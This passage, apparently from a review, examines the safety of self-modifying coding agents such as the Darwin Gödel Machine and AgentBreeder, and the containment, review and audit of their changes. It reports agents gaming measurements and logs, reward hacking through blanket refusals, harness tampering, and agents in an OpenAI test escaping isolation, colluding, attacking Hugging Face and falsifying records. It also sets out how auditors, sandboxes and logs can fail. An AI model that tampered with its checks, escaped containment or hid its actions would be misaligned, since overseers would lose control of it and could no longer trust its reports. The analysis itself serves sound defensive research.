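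### Novelty and prediction

Sheth and colleagues think that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. Their argument uses the account of novelty that Hughes and colleagues gave. Let M(t) be everything an observer has learned by time t, A(t′) the system's output at a later time t′, and L the error of the observer's prediction. The system is novel if, for every t′ after t, there is an even later time t* at which the expected error is greater:

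E[L(M(t), A(t′))] < E[L(M(t), A(t*))].

If the observer stops learning at time t, the outputs eventually become harder to predict, however far ahead the observer has looked. A safety test at time t covers only what the observer could foresee then, so an output that looks safe may be weak evidence that later ones are safe. Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety testing has to continue for as long as the system runs.

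The conclusion is sensible, but the mathematics supports it less than it may seem to. A system can be hard to predict without being dangerous. For example, nobody can say which cap set a search will find next, but the search can only produce sets of points. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of novelty doesn't imply a loss of alignment without a further assumption about human values. The definition also requires endless novelty, whereas progress with hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred iterations. Hughes and colleagues expect earlier open-ended systems to run out of novelty as well.

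Real self-modification can still be hard to predict over a single step. Two of the DGM's agents came from similar requests for finer control over file editing. One added new options to the existing edit command and solved 23.3 per cent of its tasks. The other replaced the command with a simpler one that swaps an exact piece of text, and it solved 40.5 per cent. The second agent had also inherited a way to view selected lines, so the edit command doesn't explain the whole difference. Someone who had read only the two requests could hardly have predicted such different results.

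### Faults in the improver

A fault in the improver can add new faults to every later version, while a fault in the code that solves tasks stays where it is until a later change removes it. Suppose each change has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a security hole, and the improver runs a test that catches nine holes in ten. After 20 changes, the chance that at least one hole has gone undetected is about 10 per cent. If an early change removes the test, that chance rises to about 64 per cent.

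Selection may not penalize such a change. Under the scoring in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, for example, an improver that skips the security test would score at least as high, unless the programs it improves are also scored on security.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a harmful self-modification carries over to new tasks. The best indirect evidence comes from hyperagents, where an evolved improver was useful on a new task even with the original task agent. If useful changes carry over, harmful ones probably do too.

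Shao and colleagues found something similar when they gave agents 25 pairs of tasks that involved writing a tool and then reusing it. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive in the first task, then use it in the second on an archive built to overwrite other files. Averaged over eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks. The cause was a flawed tool in 34.5 per cent of the second tasks, and in the other 31 per cent the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The researchers designed the tasks around known vulnerabilities, so these aren't rates for everyday work.

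### Creativity against control

These risks could also arise in a search with a fixed goal, but Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended search makes them harder to control because its designers specify their goals less directly. They distinguish what the designers want (the *ideal objective*), what the search rewards (the *explicit incentives*) and what the resulting agents pursue (the *agent incentives*). Their main example is biological evolution, treated as if its purpose had been to produce beneficial intelligence. The last column applies the same terms to the DGM.

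| Level | Biological evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Beneficial general intelligence | A capable and safe coding agent |
| Explicit incentives | Surviving and reproducing | Solving benchmark tasks and still being able to edit code |
| Agent incentives | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives | Whatever the model and its prompts lead it to pursue |

In most machine learning, the explicit incentive directly encodes the objective, such as accuracy for a classifier. In open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about what conditions will lead to something good. Evolution produced intelligence even though the explicit incentives were survival and reproduction, and human desires then drifted away from reproduction. People use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

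Ecoffet and colleagues don't think this drift is always bad. Much of what people value, such as justice or deep thought, became possible because they stopped treating reproduction as their only purpose. An AI system might likewise outgrow a crude incentive, unless its designer tied it tightly to that incentive. But the human example shows only that some minds moved away from their original incentive in a direction they themselves approve of. Ecoffet and colleagues themselves cite the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a highly intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, so a capable agent needn't drift towards anything people would welcome.

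They compare the choice to two societies that want the same technology. One shares all its research freely and risks spreading dangerous discoveries, while the other controls what its scientists study and may never develop the technology. Sheth and colleagues make the stricter claim that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty must make the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, whose store of add-ons reportedly grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. One project whose growth outpaced its security doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable. A faster automatic security check, for example, could improve both safety and speed.

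How much of this applies to the DGM depends on how open-ended it is. Its benchmark measures what its designers want fairly directly, much more so than survival does in evolution. The archive keeps weak agents, but the choice of parents still depends on scores. The argument of Ecoffet and colleagues is stronger for future systems that also invent their own tasks, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a next step.

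### How far the replies go

Zhang and colleagues report no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents. They are confident that their work was never unsafe, though they say scaled-up versions could be. Part of their case is that the DGM can't change its language model. A frozen model limits what the agent can do and keeps whatever the model learned in safety training. But both agents in the table of refusals had frozen models and fulfilled many more harmful requests. Users can also move an evolved scaffold to a stronger model, as Zhang and colleagues did.

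The DGM's narrow task also leaves little room for harm during the run, since it edits its own Python code and works on programming problems in a sandbox. But the effects of a narrow task aren't necessarily narrow, since the agents that Shao and colleagues tested had also worked only on ordinary programming.

The strongest reply is that people can read the changes. A change to a scaffold is a few to a few hundred lines of code with a known parent, whereas training a neural network can alter billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. This weakens the complaint by Sheth and colleagues that open-ended systems are hard to trace, at least for systems that record every change as the DGM does. Sakana AI credits this record with exposing the removal of the markers. But the record helps only if someone looks, and a slow loss of refusals would give no signal as obvious as a perfect score on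 a safety test.

Self-modification could improve safety if the score rewarded safety. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety and transparency to the evaluation, and their experiment on invented tool use was a small trial of this. It produced both a partial repair and an agent that gamed the measurement, so selecting for safety can work but also adds another score for the search to exploit. Shao and colleagues found that simple repairs after self-modification restored only part of the lost safety. When they told the memory agent to treat its stored strategies as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4.

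### Is improvement speeding itself up?

All these risks would be more urgent if each self-improvement made the next one faster, because people would have less and less time to notice a problem. The experiments with self-modifying agents don't show this acceleration. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that studies don't yet establish reliably accelerating improvement.

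AI companies use their models to help develop the next ones, which is self-improvement on a larger scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up even without more researchers or computers. They call such an acceleration *self-sustaining*. This is a weaker condition than an "intelligence explosion", which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time.

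Their model follows a loop. Better AI adds to research effort, research makes training algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. Each step has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1 per cent. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capabilities) > 1.

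Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, and put the effect of efficiency on capabilities at 6.5. The product of these two values and the gain in research productivity per index point exceeds 1 only if that gain is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate a gain of around 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, which gives a product of 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59.

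Below the threshold, feedback still speeds up progress. In the model's simplest form, it multiplies the steady growth rate driven by outside inputs by 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4. But progress would slow if the supply of researchers and computers stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback has been getting stronger, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

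The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well. One cited estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. If research effort has instead been growing fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent. Fivefold growth is possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

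The developers' own measurements all show gains, but they are hard to convert into estimates of research progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, which says engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, where self-reported productivity gains were roughly fourfold. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. More code isn't necessarily more research, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them. The Decoder mentions similar claims from other companies. MiniMax, for example, says its M2.7 model improved its own training process over more than 100 autonomous rounds, though the gains can shrink from one round to the next.

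Running experiments may limit progress more than writing code does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. An AI system that writes experiments faster still has to wait for a computer to run them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that part of each gain may be lost during testing, training and deployment, and that how quickly any acceleration would appear depends partly on how long the remaining gain takes to improve research.

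Evolutionary search is most useful where a computer can check the result with little computation, such as in making a training program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this kind of work, and they warn that it could cause a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training has two parts that each take half the computing time, and AI can speed up only one. Making that part ten times faster makes the whole process 1.8 times faster, and further improvements to it can never make the whole process more than twice as fast. Growth would then slow again unless AI also became good at the other part, which may include tasks that are harder to test automatically, such as designing new model architectures.

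## Containment, review and approval of self-generated code

A self-modifying agent has to run each new version of itself before anyone knows whether that version is any good, so the fitness test can't protect the computer it runs on. A high score also doesn't show that a change is suitable for real use. Other safeguards are needed, each against a different failure.

### One change from proposal to release

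Suppose a coding agent proposes to speed itself up by storing test results and reusing them when a project's files haven't changed. A programmer might well suggest the same thing. But if the agent overlooks a changed file, it will reuse an old result and mistake a broken program for a working one.

An agent that changes its own code should have permission to edit only a copy of that code, so that it can't change its tests or the rule that selects agents. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, describes an agent built roughly this way. It can rewrite its whole scaffold, but a fixed program underneath calls the model, runs commands and records what happens. Before accepting a new version, Xu's software checks that the edits stay inside the scaffold, that they don't add too many lines and that the new version can finish a task with a simulated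 model. If a version fails, the old one stays in place.

The new version then runs in a sandbox, where a mistaken delete command destroys only a temporary copy of a project. By default the sandbox should have no network connection and no passwords or keys. Without them, the agent can't look up benchmark answers, send private data elsewhere or use someone's account. However, most of these agents call a language model over the internet, which requires a connection and a key. A small relay program outside the sandbox can hold the key and forward only requests to the model.

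Limits on each version's time, memory and spending stop it if it loops forever or keeps starting new processes. The whole run needs a limit too, because costs that might not look alarming for one version add up. The DGM's run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, or about $275 for each of its 80 agents.

The evaluator runs under a separate account, with tests that the agent can't edit. The agent must also be unable to edit the log. In the DGM's experiment on hallucinated tool use, the record of tool calls came from code that the agent could edit. If the sandbox had kept its own record of every command, agent 114's change would have left that record intact, and anyone could still have compared it with the agent's output to find tests that the agent claimed to have run but hadn't.

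If a change to the agent's code scores well on the tests, a person reads it and looks for behavior the tests didn't cover, such as when the agent discards its stored results. The approval should apply only to the exact version that person read, so that it doesn't cover alterations the agent makes afterwards.

The approved version starts with a small share of real tasks while the old version handles the rest. Suppose the stored results cause an error in one task in 1,000. A benchmark of 200 tasks has an 18 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and a trial on 1,000 real tasks has a 63 per cent chance.

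If the trial goes badly, the operators roll back to the old version. They have to restore the agent's stored data as well as its code, since the data may also be wrong. Rollback can't undo a sent message or a leaked password, so irreversible actions need approval first.

### What the developers report

The teams behind the three best-known systems describe some of these safeguards.

| | DGM | Hyperagents | AlphaEvolve |
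|---|---|---|---|
| Code the system can change | Its own scaffold | Its own scaffold, including the improvement procedure | Marked parts of a user's program |
| Fixed parts | Archive and selection rules | Tests and, in the main experiments, selection rules | Evaluation function and unmarked code |
| Isolation | Sandbox with time limits and limited network access | Containers with resource limits and no general external network access | Google Cloud advises users to reject unsafe programs before running them |
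| Records | Working agents, with their changes and scores | Prompts, tool calls, changes, failures and scores | Programs, with their scores and outputs |

AlphaEvolve doesn't rewrite itself, so it needs fewer safeguards against self-modification. Its users still have to run many unfamiliar programs safely and decide whether to trust the one that scores best.

Zhang and colleagues say they monitored the DGM's performance and code changes and didn't use the evolved agents in real software development. Outsiders can read the changes in the published logs, but they can't tell from them how closely anyone watched the runs or whether anything escaped the sandbox. The paper is also inconsistent about what the agents could edit. Its safety discussion mentions only the agent's own Python code, while its ethics statement adds "evaluation harnesses". Zhang and colleagues warn users of the published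 program that it runs untrusted code, which may behave destructively, though they consider overt malice highly unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues report that their hyperagents had no access to the test tasks, which were used only for the final evaluation. But *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that an outside team found and fixed an accidental answer-key leak in the hyperagents code, then found the same problem in the DGM. Outside checks are useful for catching such leaks, though this one doesn't show that any agent used the answers.

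Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, checked the published runs more broadly. They looked for *harness tampering*, meaning changes that make an agent look better without making it better, break rules about access, or leave records false or incomplete. Their auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models they tested, flagged at least one edit in 63.1 per cent of the DGM's iterations and 73.6 per cent of the hyperagents'. The final best agents still contained an average of 3.5 flagged edits for the DGM and 5.2 for the hyperagents, some of them from the first ten iterations.

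These rates probably include many false alarms. To test their auditors, Wang and colleagues planted harmful edits in real changes, along with harmless edits that seemed to serve the same purpose. Luna found 74.9 per cent of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. If an iteration contained ten such harmless edits, and Luna's errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 48 per cent. Ordinary edits probably look less suspicious than the planted ones, so the real false-alarm rate may be lower. Wang and colleagues checked only a sample of the auditor's findings by hand.

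The audit is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' report that they found no harmful or malicious behaviour, because it counted flaws whatever their purpose, and an incomplete record may do no harm in a sandbox. But the audit suggests that many questionable edits survived selection and that nobody removed them.

### More changes than people can read

One person would need more than a year and a half to read 10,000 changes at 20 minutes each, but a model can read them first and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 involve tampering and each change is a single edit, so the error rates from Wang and colleagues apply directly. GPT-5.6 Sol is the most expensive model they tested.

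| Auditor | Tampered changes flagged | Harmless changes flagged | Human reading time | Tampered changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75 | 624 | 233 hours | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 921 | 336 hours | 13 |

The reading would take a reviewer six to eight weeks of full-time work. At the prices Wang and colleagues paid per sample, running the two models would cost about $44 and $1,350, so most of the expense is the reviewer's time. With either model, about nine flags in ten are false alarms. A reviewer who sees so many false alarms may start approving changes without reading them properly.

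The reviewer can also read a random sample of the unflagged changes. If a sample of 300 contains no tampering, the reviewer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the unflagged changes involve tampering. But some of the unread changes may still involve it. In the example with Luna, a sample of 300 has a 45 per cent chance of containing none of the 25 missed changes.

Another option is to review changes by risk. Software sorts them by the files they touch, and a person reads every change that affects network access, passwords, logs, the test runner or the improvement procedure. Someone would then have read agent 114's change to the tool log, even though it looked like routine cleanup. In the audit, 30 per cent of the flagged edits in the DGM concerned record-keeping. But this rule would miss changes like the harmless-looking workflow in the study by Shao and colleagues,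 which made an agent refuse far fewer harmful requests. Reviewers would have to test the agent's behaviour to catch such a change.

*Stopping rules* can keep a search from producing changes faster than people can review them. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each change can read 24 in an eight-hour day. If the system produces 100 changes a day and half of them need reading, the backlog grows by 26 a day. The search could pause automatically whenever the backlog exceeds two days' work. It could also pause after a sudden jump in the score, a decline on a safety test or any attempt to leave the sandbox. The operators should choose these rules before the run, because they may not want to interrupt it once it has produced a promising result.

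Xu limited new code to 500 lines in the first round and gradually reduced the limit to 100 lines in the fifth. Xu did this to keep the agent from collecting rules that suited only individual tasks, but such limits also help reviewers, because smaller changes are easier to read.

These controls depend on people being able to understand the changes. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes SICA, a coding agent that edits its own codebase, and counts human oversight of everything the agent does as a main safeguard. The paper acknowledges that this oversight is clearly inadequate by itself if the system also updates its model's weights.

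### Making safety part of the score

SICA's developers also suggest adding safety tests to the benchmark, so that each version must pass them before it can write the next one. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) made safety a criterion for selecting parents and measured the results.

AgentBreeder evolves scaffolds, which can combine several model calls to answer a question. It starts with seven human-designed scaffolds. In each generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new ones by changing one scaffold or combining two. Every scaffold gets a capability score from an ordinary benchmark and a safety score from another model, which judges the scaffold's answers to prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. AgentBreeder then groups scaffolds with similar code and picks parents from the Pareto frontier of each group.

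Rosser and Foerster ran this search for 20 generations on each of three benchmarks covering reading, general knowledge and science. They tested the resulting scaffolds on new questions and on a helpfulness test that had played no part in selection. The starting scaffold in the table is the safest of the seven.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Starting | 71.4 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
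| Reading | Safest evolved | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Knowledge | Starting | 79.2 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| Knowledge | Safest evolved | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Science | Starting | 30.8 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| Science | Safest evolved | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| Science | Best balance of all three scores | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Most of the safety gains are far too large to be noise. Rosser and Foerster report that safety improved by an average of 79.4 per cent, with capability maintained or improved. The capability claim overstates the results on the reading benchmark, where the safest evolved scaffold lost more than nine points of capability.

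The safety score of 95.2 on the science benchmark came from reward hacking. Some scaffolds had learned to refuse questions outside their subject with replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The helpfulness test exposed this, and Rosser and Foerster excluded such scaffolds when they chose the best one. They could have made helpfulness a third objective, but the search could then have exploited that test too, so at least one check has to stay outside the score.

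A Pareto search also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. The evolved scaffold with the best reading score, 79.0, had a safety score of only 46.4. The search can keep such a scaffold as a parent because no other scaffold beats it on both measures. A requirement that an agent must always meet, such as never revealing a password, needs a pass-or-fail check.

A fitness penalty for leaving the sandbox isn't enough to contain an agent, because it would apply only after the agent had escaped. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

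Rosser and Foerster also reversed the safety score to search for unsafe scaffolds. After ten generations, the most harmful scaffold scored 81.6 for harm, compared with 76.8 for the worst starting scaffold. The margins of error overlap, so this only weakly supports their claim that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones. When they selected for capability alone, safety changed little. A search that ignores safety therefore doesn't always reduce it, although it did in the experiments by Shao and colleagues.

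### When isolation failed

During an OpenAI cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards in July 2026, AI agents broke out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The agents weren't part of an evolutionary search, so the incident reveals little about how evolved agents behave, but it is strong evidence that isolation can fail when agents are capable enough.

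METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

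The agents believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions, so many also looked for ways to falsify it. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI wasn't using such a check. Agents may therefore tamper with logs because of what they believe about a test, even if the belief is wrong.

The agents had communicated through a shared service that they were allowed to use for installing software packages. Many programming agents need packages, and Xu's agents could also reach package sites but not the rest of the internet. It is safer to give each sandbox its own read-only copy of the packages it needs, so that agents have no shared service they could use to send messages.

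OpenAI had also received warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. The evaluation continued anyway. Detecting an escape helps only if the alert stops the run or reaches someone who can stop it.

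### Company promises and outside checks

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. CyberScoop lists some of the promised changes, including restricted network access during tests, isolation of risky projects and alerts to staff within 30 minutes. These promises are specific enough for outsiders to check, but only with OpenAI's cooperation.

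OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published thresholds for automated AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set one threshold for models that help researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and a higher one for fully automated AI research. OpenAI promised to halt development at the higher threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. The companies write these rules themselves and can change them.

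A threshold test also has to include the scaffold. A company that tested only the DGM's starting agent would have greatly underestimated what the same language model could do in the best evolved agent.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Rosser and Foerster propose different kinds of safety case for scaffolds, depending on how much of a scaffold's inner workings people can see. If an agent modifies itself, its next change could easily make the argument outdated. The argument would last longer if it relied on parts the agent can't edit, such as the sandbox and the outside log, but the July incident shows that the evidence for those parts has to be good.

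Outside audits still depend heavily on the company being audited. METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free model access. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed deeper investigations into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

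### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. But these duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the EU market. The Next Web reports that the reporting rules may not cover the internal OpenAI model that carried out most of the July attack.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models that companies use internally. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that an internal model gets around human oversight. They must follow the plan, but they decide much of what it contains. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

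Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 has separate rules for agents that rewrite their own code. The EU law exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation. A university group that evolves a scaffold around a company's model would probably have no duty under either law to sandbox its agents or have a person review their changes.
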